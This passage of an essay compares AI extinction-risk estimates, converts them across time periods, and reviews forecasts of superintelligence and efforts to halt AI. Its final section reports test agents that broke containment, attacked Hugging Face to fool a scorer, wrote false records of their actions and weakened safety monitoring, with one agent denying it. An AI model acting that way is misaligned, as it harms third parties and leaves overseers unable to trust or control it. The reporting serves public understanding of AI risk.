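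The line came from Thompson's question and has no special importance for policy. Hickman suggests that policymakers first decide what level of risk they would find unacceptable. Bengio sets that level at 1%, and Soares thinks 10% is already far too high. Someone whose estimate ranges from 2% to 60% can't tell whether Soares is right about the next decade, but can conclude that the risk is above Bengio's limit.

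## Comparing the estimates for the same event and period

Readers can tell whether two estimates of the risk conflict by checking what each person was estimating, without knowing how large the risk is. The table lists the main figures with the event, period and condition for each, and gives the median for groups.

| Who | Date | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | October 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | None stated | More than 50% |
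| Turner | October 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | None stated | One in three |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | None stated | More than 10% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | Extinction | Probably ten years | None stated | 10% is "not unreasonable" |
| Hinton | October 2026 | Extinction | Next few decades | None stated | 10–20% |
| Soares | August 2025 | Extinction | None stated | Current trends continue | At least 95% |
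| Shlegeris | 2026 | AI takeover | Ten years | None stated | About 35% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | None | 15% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated | About 10% |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Collapse of civilisation | None stated | None stated | 10–25% |
| Musk, according to Cruz | September 2026 | AI destroys humanity | None stated | None stated | 10–20% |
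| Bengio | July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None stated | None stated | About 20% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | None stated | 25% |
| Worried experts | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | None stated | 20% |
| Sceptics in the same study | 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | None stated | 0.12% |
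| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | None stated | 5% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2050 | None | 2% |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2050 | Rapid progress by 2030 | 5% |
| XPT AI experts | 2022 | Extinction, or under 5,000 survivors | By 2050 | None | 1.1% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction, or under 5,000 survivors | By 2050 | None | 0.03% |

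Only the first four rows can be compared directly, and Hinton's place among them depends on his having meant ten years.

### What follows without any conversion

A person's estimate can't consistently fall when the period gets longer or the event gets broader. For example, it would be inconsistent to think extinction within ten years is more likely than extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. AI Impacts' *FAQ* applies the same rule to its survey of researchers, saying that a 5% chance within 100 years is presumably at least a 5% chance for all time.

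The median AI safety leader gave a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment before 2100. Their estimate for extinction alone by 2036 could therefore be anywhere from zero to 25%, while Soares's is above 50%. They disagree with Soares whatever they believe about when superintelligence will arrive or what it would do with people.

The safety leaders' estimate covers more years and an additional outcome. Limiting it to the event and period in Soares's estimate could not raise it, so the gap between the two would, if anything, widen.

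The same test applies to several other rows. Hinton told *The Guardian* in October that AI had a 10–20% chance of causing human extinction over the next few decades, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported, so his ten-year estimate can't exceed 20%. Amodei's can't exceed 25%, since extinction would also end civilisation. Even the worried side in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study had a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100.

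This reasoning applies only to one person's beliefs at one time. A safety leader who answered 25% in February 2026 could have said 60% in October without contradiction if they had changed their mind. Christiano's one-year figure more than doubled in two months, so such changes happen. The limit is weakest for the 2022 tournament, because its participants had not yet seen ChatGPT.

The test is inconclusive for some people's estimates. Hubinger said "more than 10%", which is consistent with 60%. Kokotajlo's 70% covers a broader event and has no end date, so it is consistent with any figure for extinction by 2036 from zero to 70%. Christiano's 15% covers a broader event than Soares's but a much shorter period. Extending the period would raise Christiano's figure, but narrowing the event would lower it, and logic alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

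An older guess by Christiano covers a period that starts when someone builds powerful AI, meaning AI able to make human labour obsolete. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, he put the chance that most humans die within ten years of that point at 20%. If the AI were built in 2034, the period would run until 2044, well past Soares's deadline. So when Christiano made that guess, his estimate of extinction within the next ten years would have been below 20%, and probably far below it, because it would also have had to allow for the AI arriving late.

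### Converting at a constant yearly risk

The simplest way to convert between periods is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If the yearly risk is *r*, humanity's chance of surviving *N* years is (1 − *r*)^*N*, and the chance of extinction by then is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*. A total risk of *P* over *N* years therefore corresponds to a yearly risk of *r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*N*).

Soares's minimum of 50% over ten years is equivalent to a constant risk of about 6.7% a year, or 1 − 0.5^(1/10). This is higher than 5% because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before. Turner's one in three is about 4% a year, and Hubinger's 10% is about 1.05% a year. On this measure, Soares's minimum is more than six times Hubinger's.

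For estimates over longer periods, the useful figure is the share of the risk that falls in the first ten years. The third column of the next table shows the same calculation, but assumes that 80% of the total risk falls in those ten years.

| Estimate | First ten years, constant risk | First ten years, 80% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, 25% before 2100 | 3.8% | 20% |
| Hinton, 10–20% (taking "few decades" as 30 years) | 3.5–7.2% | 8–16% |
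| Worried experts, 20% by 2100 | 2.8% | 16% |
| AI researchers, 5% within 100 years | 0.5% | 4% |

The constant-risk column shows how far a reader can misjudge an estimate when a headline omits its period. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) omits the period of Hubinger's estimate. A reader who assumed that his 10% covered the period to 2100 would convert it to about 1.4% for the next ten years, a seventh of his actual estimate for those years.

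### Why the risk is unlikely to be constant

A surgeon may tell a patient that an operation carries a 5% risk of death. Most of that risk comes during the operation and soon afterwards, and a patient who recovers is fairly safe, so nobody would spread the 5% evenly over a year and conclude that the patient has about a 0.1% chance of dying in any given week.

Risk from superintelligence may follow a similar pattern. Superintelligence can't kill anyone until someone builds it. Soon after that, people either lose control of it or find that they can keep control, in which case much of the danger may be over. If it arrives around 2032, most of the century's risk could fall within a few years.

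Assuming a constant annual risk can be very misleading, as it is for Soares. At 6.7% a year, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be 99.4%. Soares has never given that figure, and he told Carlsmith in 2021 that the odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070.

The 80% column is therefore probably closer to what many safety leaders believe, since their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. On that assumption, 20 points of their 25% fall in the first decade, or about 2.2% a year. That 20% is five times the constant-rate estimate for the decade. The other five points fall over the following 64 years and come to about 0.1% a year, if humanity has kept control until then. Even if the safety leaders expected all the risk in the first decade, their estimate would still be 25%, including disempowerment, so changing the assumption can't close the gap with Soares.

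Other groups expect the danger to come later. Hadshar reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction by 2100. At a constant rate, that would be about 0.04% by the end of 2030, but they gave 0.0001%, about 400 times less. The AI experts' median of 3% by 2100 would be about 0.3% by 2030, and they gave 0.02%. Assuming a constant rate therefore overstates both groups' near-term estimates. It's better to start from their 2030 estimates and spread the increase between 2030 and 2050 over those years. This gives roughly 0.3% by late 2036 for the AI experts and roughly 0.01% for the superforecasters.

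A constant yearly risk works better for smaller disasters, because they can happen before superintelligence exists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. If such an event occurs, the experts thought it equally likely to come before or after 2035. Multiplying the two medians (62% and 50%) gives 31% by 2035, and a constant yearly risk that reaches 62% by 2050 gives the same figure.

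Hinton's two figures for extinction seem inconsistent if he expects a constant risk. A 10% risk per decade compounds to 27% over 30 years, more than the 10–20% he gave *The Guardian*. The figures are compatible if he expects most of the danger soon, which roughly matches what he told the BBC. According to ifeng, he once thought the catastrophe might be 30 to 50 years away, later 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or even less.

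But Hinton may not intend his numbers to be precise enough for this kind of calculation. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure was unscientific. According to ifeng, Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction, only conveying that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He compared it to being told that a car has a 10% chance of overturning, which is enough reason not to get in.

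Christiano's figures need the most caution, because extending a short-term estimate to ten years magnifies any mistake about how the risk changes over time. His September estimate of 15% over three years would become 42% over ten at a constant rate. His November estimate of 10% in one year would become 65%, which is higher than Soares's minimum, but it is for takeover rather than extinction. Christiano has not given either ten-year figure himself. His September estimates of 4% for the first year and 15% for three years imply that he expected the risk to rise to about 6% in each of the second and third years. If the risk then fell because people had already either solved the problem or lost control, his ten-year figure could be little more than 15%.

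### From takeover to extinction

Shlegeris's 35% estimate covers the same period but is for AI takeover rather than extinction. Multiplying it by Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, from Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, gives about a 9% chance of extinction.

Some of that 9% falls after the ten-year period, because the 35% includes takeovers as late as 2035 and Greenblatt's 25% covers the 300 years after a takeover. He expects most of the deaths to come within a few years but thinks the last ones could take much longer. If extinction were complete within the ten years in half of these cases, the comparable figure would be a little over 4%. His definition of death also differs slightly from the usual one, because it includes people whom AI changes beyond recognition without their informed consent.

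Any one person's risk of dying from an AI takeover is higher than the risk of extinction. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill about half of the people alive at the time, on average across possible outcomes. Combined with Shlegeris's 35%, this gives someone alive today roughly a 17.5% chance of dying from a takeover that happens in the next ten years, though the death itself could come later. That is about twice the chance of extinction. Soares's 2025 remark about a newborn child was also about one person's risk, so comparing it with an estimate of extinction requires adjusting for survivors.

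The 25% is open to dispute. Greenblatt calls the subject very speculative and says that changing his answer from 10% to 90% probably shouldn't alter what people do. In this comparison, that change would raise the result from 3.5% to 31.5%. John Clark Levin, who criticised Greenblatt's notes on LessWrong, expects a takeover to end either in relatively few deaths or in extinction, with much less chance of anything in between. Even if every takeover were certain to kill everyone within the period, Shlegeris's estimate would give only a 35% chance of extinction.

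In September, Turner put the chance of takeover at one in three, and in October he gave the same figure for extinction. If he meant takeover both times and agreed with Greenblatt about the rest, the same multiplication would put his estimate of extinction at about 8%, close to Shlegeris's and below Hubinger's minimum.

### From a near-certain claim to "more than 50%"

Soares's best-known claim assumes that someone builds superintelligence. Gioino summarises Soares's book as arguing that a superintelligence built with today's methods would "almost certainly" end human life. An unconditional estimate for the next ten years would multiply that probability by the chance that someone builds one early enough for everyone to die within the period. It would also add any risk from AI if nobody does, which is small on Soares's account.

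If "almost certainly" means 95% and superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving early enough, the result is 0.95 × 0.6 = 57%, which fits what he told Thompson. If that chance is 30%, the result is 28.5%, which is too low. The result passes 50% when the chance is about 53%, so he only has to think superintelligence is slightly more likely than not to arrive in time.

The dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the same 95% gives at most 19%. The safety leaders' median was an even chance of AGI by 2033, so a typical member might put the chance at around 60% by 2036. That would again give 57%, which is close to Soares's estimate, but the result would be lower if superintelligence took several more years to follow AGI.

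Another version of the calculation keeps the early dates but changes the assumed outcome. If the typical safety leader is almost sure that someone will build superintelligence before 2100, their 25% is roughly the chance of extinction or disempowerment once it exists. Multiplying that by 60% gives a 15% chance within ten years. Adopting either the LEAP experts' dates or the safety leaders' view of the outcome therefore lowers the 57% estimate by about the same amount.

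In LEAP's forecasts for rapid AI progress, the chance that AI kills over a tenth of humanity rises from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050. If it rises evenly, the chance is about 2% by late 2036. Soares's figure is at least 25 times higher, even though it is for a narrower event and does not assume rapid progress.

Reports sometimes add a condition that the speaker did not state. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, presented Hubinger's 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger did not use those words when he gave the estimate. If he had meant that, his unconditional minimum would be lower. For example, if there were a 40% chance of proper safeguards and they removed the risk entirely, the minimum would be 0.6 × 10% = 6%. As Hubinger worded it, the 10% already allows for the possibility that safeguards work.

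## When superintelligence might arrive, and whether governments would stop it

Soares's estimate depends on someone building superintelligence early enough for everyone to be dead by about October 2036. Two more things would then have to happen: people lose control of it, and it kills everyone in time. If Soares is 95% sure of each of these steps, he has to give superintelligence at least a 55% chance of being built early enough. That minimum rises to 62% if he is 90% sure of each step, and to 78% if he is 80% sure. If an AI took two years to become self-sufficient and kill everyone, someone would have to build it by late 2034.

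Most published forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive assume that nobody deliberately stops AI development. Readers can use them to judge whether Soares's dates are plausible, but would still need to lower the forecast probabilities to account for a possible halt.

### Current forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind "AI 2027". Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term refers roughly to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what Soares means by superintelligence, would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate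 slowdown.

These dates are much earlier than the group's previous ones. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecast when AI would reach an easier milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

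They changed their minds mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even under Kokotajlo's model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues estimated the new date in several ways, but most of these methods use data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

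Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the group's forecast is slightly too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Metaculus users expect the first "general AI system" in November 2030, with a 75% chance by October 2036, when Soares's ten-year period ends. According to The Decoder, the system must have broad expertise, robotic skills and the ability to pass a Turing test in which judges try to expose it as a machine. This describes human-level AI rather than superintelligence. On another question, users expect superintelligence 28 months after a weaker form of general AI, which they expect in September 2027. Adding those medians puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the general AI system. It makes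 little sense for superintelligence to come first, though far fewer people answered the question about it.

In late 2025, the Metaculus date for general AI was June 2033, so it has moved more than two years closer in about a year. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, most of the forecasters it follows who changed their dates during 2025 made them later, but everyone who changed their dates between January and April 2026 made them earlier.

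In September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. AI companies gain from sounding close to a breakthrough, but Todd found that their leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. What they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. If OpenAI likewise takes up to three times as long as it expects, it will have the automated researcher by March 2031.

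Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", gives later dates in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He says he mostly follows Lifland's dates, so he may have changed his own since Lifland revised them.

| Source | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
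| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus | General AI, including robotics | Median November 2030 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats nine in ten professionals at non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

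Soares's figure cannot be right if the expert panel's date is correct, but the AI Futures dates would easily satisfy the first step in his estimate. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before most of the year's evidence on the speed of AI progress came out.

### Evidence that progress is speeding up

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how well AI agents do the company's research. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. This is better evidence than most benchmarks because the tasks are real work rather than test questions. But researchers choose which tasks to assign, so the 46% is not a share of all research. The figure can also understate progress if researchers assign harder tasks as the agents improve.

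The agents' abilities are uneven. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. Monitoring training runs for problems is useful, but a company can't replace its researchers with a system that can do only that one job.

METR's analysis of pretraining loss points to faster progress in the models themselves. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026).

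AI may be helping to find better training methods, but a more ordinary explanation for the sharp fall in loss is that OpenAI is catching up on delayed progress. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model from around March 2026 as the combined result of two years of research. If this explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. It fits the timing that Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where he notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

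Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable, including the gains from reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining to reward a model for good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Loss also seems to change sometimes without a matching change in capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indices stayed on trend when the loss did not. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

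One of those indices did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, about when companies began to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI caused most of this acceleration, and that Anthropic's later doubling may be the same one-time gain, reached later. If so, AI's help with research explains much less of Anthropic's speed than METR guessed.

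That would weaken the case for an intelligence explosion but would not necessarily delay the predicted dates by much. One of Lifland and colleagues' methods assumes that Anthropic's recent pace continues without further acceleration, and it still predicts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027.

### Evidence that it is not

Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up in its own work and found no significant one. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed its Gemini 4 Argon model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

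According to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview published on 29 November that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Something may have changed after October, or he may have been describing how his staff now work rather than how much faster the models improve. Programmers can use AI for nearly everything and still wait just as long for experiments to finish. Until Google publishes new measurements, its October figures deserve more weight than his remark.

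Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, thinks the popular charts exaggerate what AI can do. These charts plot the length of tasks AI can finish, measured by how long a person would take. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extended the benchmark trend to 1 September 2026 and got 26.7 hours for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. His central estimates were about 12 minutes using OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes using Google's, so the benchmark figure is 133 times the first and 177 times the second.

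The twelve-minute figure is compatible with agents finishing 46% of tasks that last two to four hours, because the 80% standard is much stricter. An agent that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check everything it does. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predict.

Naam discusses several good objections to this comparison. Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, and some tasks that researchers hand over may be impossible, whereas no benchmark would include impossible tasks. He could not check whether Anthropic is ahead because it has released much less data. He says Anthropic also made METR redact the most compelling evidence from the report that the AI Futures revision relies on, so outsiders can't tell how strong the best case for a 2027 arrival is.

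Coding and mathematics may also be unusually easy to automate, because a computer can check the answer in seconds. A drug trial or a new chip factory takes months or years to show whether an idea works. Naam suspects that benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that AI is becoming harder to measure as it improves. Soares's argument requires an AI that can run power stations and factories without people, and progress in mathematics alone is weak evidence of when that will be possible.

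### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Most of the forecasts above are for AI that matches people, or that exceeds them at AI research. Soares's argument is about more capable AI, so his date also depends on how long it takes to develop that AI after reaching the level in those forecasts.

One argument for a short gap is that AI passed the best human Go players soon after it first beat professionals. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that in many fields AI has gone from below a child's level to an expert's within a few years, and that the distance from expert to genius is smaller. AI that does AI research could shorten the gap further through the feedback loop Christiano expects.

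One argument for a long gap is that automated researchers would share a limited supply of chips. Nobody knows how fast research goes when talent is plentiful but the computing power to test ideas is scarce, and Alexander thinks this shortage could make self-improvement fizzle out. AI would also have less human work to learn from at the top of a field than in the middle. Inventors usually need many people to use one generation of technology before they can see how to make the next, and a very intelligent AI might have to wait for that too.

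Alexander gives a 25% chance that AI passes the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within a year of AGI, 50% within four years and 75% within ten. Combining these with his dates for AGI gives roughly a one-in-three chance of such AI by October 2036, if the time between the two doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

Alexander separately estimates the time between AGI and the point of no return, after which humans could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. His median is ten years, because an AI may need to spread through the economy first. The same calculation gives about a one-in-five chance of reaching that point by October 2036. Even if every such AI were hostile and killed everyone immediately, his figures could not support an estimate above 50%.

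The AI Futures dates could easily fit Soares's deadline. If AI better than top experts arrives in 2028, it has eight years to acquire factories and power plants. His first factor is therefore high but defensible. Some of the people who follow AI most closely would put it above 55%, and others who have studied it carefully would put it well below. People can expect AI this early without accepting the rest of his argument. Metaculus users expect general AI by 2030 but put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at 1%.

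### Could governments stop it first?

Members of the US Congress have proposed several laws, and none had passed by early December 2026. Axios reported in September that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, which is the closest to what Soares wants. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three broader proposals, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

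- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would make companies get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

A rule about release would do little to reduce the dangers of training and internal use. The SAFE AI Act would cover both, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. If that happened on 1 January 2027, they would start in July 2028, by which time the AI Futures forecasters expect AI to have already taken over AI research.

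President Donald Trump has not settled on a position. The Associated Press reported that in September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In October he announced a task force on superintelligence, and in early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The administration's position shifted this much in ten weeks and could change again, but a treaty to halt AI is the most robust regulation anyone has proposed.

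China's government sounds more worried about AI than it did. Its economic planning agency said in November that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life. That month an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it did not offer to stop AI development. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

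Alexander thinks China has reasons to accept a pause, since it is behind in the race and would benefit from more time. But he cites China experts in Washington who consider the country a very difficult negotiating partner. If the United States approached China today about a pause, he would give a 15% chance of a well-designed agreement. He gives a 40% chance that the two countries reach one sometime before the point of no return, because a frightening accident or a new American government could change the politics.

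MIRI's ban would be harder to get than the pause Alexander imagines, with inspectors in both countries' data centres and training continuing at a slow agreed rate. He is less hopeful about a complete stop, because better algorithms would eventually let small groups build dangerous AI with few chips. A ban as long as MIRI wants would therefore have to keep controlling chips, and perhaps research, long after the first agreement.

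AI companies might slow down without a treaty. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In November, Pachocki proposed that companies agree on "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer welcomed the idea. In reply, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but warned of drawbacks. As Lorica explains, a company that reached the limit could shift its effort to reinforcement learning, or use the waiting time to find better training methods.

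The companies proposing the limits would have to obey them. But a voluntary limit lasts only as long as every leading company keeps to it, and each would gain a great deal by being the first to break it.

### How much a halt lowers the estimate

An effective halt here means one that starts in time and prevents extinction for the rest of the ten years. If its probability is *h*, the unconditional risk is (1 − *h*) multiplied by the risk without it. Soares says the unconditional risk is above 50%, so the more likely he thinks a halt is, the higher he must put the risk without one. The last column of the table assumes he puts loss of control and death within the ten years at 95% each.

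| Chance of an effective halt | Risk of extinction needed without one | Chance of superintelligence in time needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 56% | 62% |
| 20% | 63% | 69% |
| 40% | 83% | 92% |
| 45% | 91% | Impossible (over 100%) |

Soares can therefore believe that a halt is possible and still give his estimate, as long as he thinks it probably won't happen. If he puts the chance of a halt at 20%, he must expect superintelligence not much later than the dates on Metaculus. If he puts it at 40%, he must be almost as confident that superintelligence will come early as he is that it would lead to extinction.

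The formula is hard to apply because the same events can affect both the risk without a halt and the chance of a halt. If AI develops slowly and causes frightening accidents first, a halt is more likely, and the risk without one is also lower. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. With fast progress, the risk without a halt is 80% and the chance of a halt is 10%. With slow progress, the risk is 20% and the chance of a halt is 70%. Multiplying the average risk, 50%, by the average chance of no halt, 60%, gives 30%. The correct total is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 39%, which is higher because halts are more likely when the risk is lower.

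Alexander gives this as one reason for not lowering his own p(doom). He had put it at 20% before he thought a pause was realistic. A 40% chance of a pause would seem to reduce it to 12%, but he has kept it at 20%, after rounding. His other reason is that a pause mostly delays the danger, and delay doesn't lower an estimate that has no deadline.

A pause can lower a ten-year risk estimate just by delaying the danger. Alexander thinks a good pause could delay superintelligence by 20 to 50 years, so one that began in 2028 would postpone the danger until well after October 2036, when the period covered by Soares's estimate ends. That would remove nearly all the risk in his estimate, even if researchers made no progress on alignment and the danger was just as great when the pause ended.

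## Whether control would be lost, and whether that would kill everyone

The other two factors in Soares's estimate are whether people would lose control of superintelligence once someone had built it, and whether it would then kill everyone in time. Evidence about control grew considerably in 2026, when AI agents broke out of their test environments and attacked another company. Views on whether an AI in control would kill everyone still rest almost entirely on argument.

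### The claim that there is only one chance

MIRI claims that present training methods can't reliably give an AI the goals its makers intend, which Soares supports with his comparison to evolution. It also claims that nobody could correct the mistake in a superintelligence, because it would have a reason to stop people from changing its goals and the ability to succeed. Engineers usually make a technology safe by watching it fail and fixing the fault. MIRI thinks this works for AI only until one is powerful enough to take over.

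People who expect alignment to improve step by step think developers can keep using trial and error, testing each model, finding its faults, changing the training and using other AI systems to watch it. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, few of its faults should be entirely new. Two readers argue about this in the comments on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research. One says that developers have to get a superintelligence right on the first try, because otherwise "it kills you with no counterplay". The other replies that nobody has demonstrated this, and that it assumes an AI that improves itself very suddenly or resists correction.

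Even if AI progresses gradually, developers have to avoid a permanent failure many times in a row. If there were ten successive generations of AI, each powerful enough that a serious failure would be permanent, and each had a 7% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%. For the total to reach 95%, each generation would need about a 26% chance. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the generations are independent, which they would not be. Companies reuse their methods, so a method that works once will probably work again, but a hidden fault could also pass from one generation to the next.

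### The Hugging Face incident

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. It listed three conditions for losing control: an AI has the necessary abilities, tends to use them against human control, and is given enough access to do harm. Models had shown simple versions of these abilities in laboratories, where some had switched off a simulated monitoring system and then lied about it. But they usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they lost track of long tasks.

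Five months later, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company meant to keep offline and separate from one another found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that three investigators from METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt's summary of their findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), put the number of agents using an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July at about 1,200. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and the agents got into dozens of its servers without a human directing the individual steps.

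The agents were trying to pass a test. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack did not raise their scores. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

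Some of the agents' behaviour is harder to explain as an attempt to pass. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that agents often helped others when this did nothing for their own tasks. Some ended their own attempts early to get information for the group. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained false records of what an agent had done, though the false records they saw were small, obvious trials. The agents were trying to mislead the scorer, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. A few refused to take part and gave ethical reasons.

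OpenAI missed an early warning. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. OpenAI was not running its system for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests.

This was the largest known case, but METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic had also reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat. *Fortune* reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. ABC News reported two more on 20 October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then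 falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

### A security failure or an alignment failure

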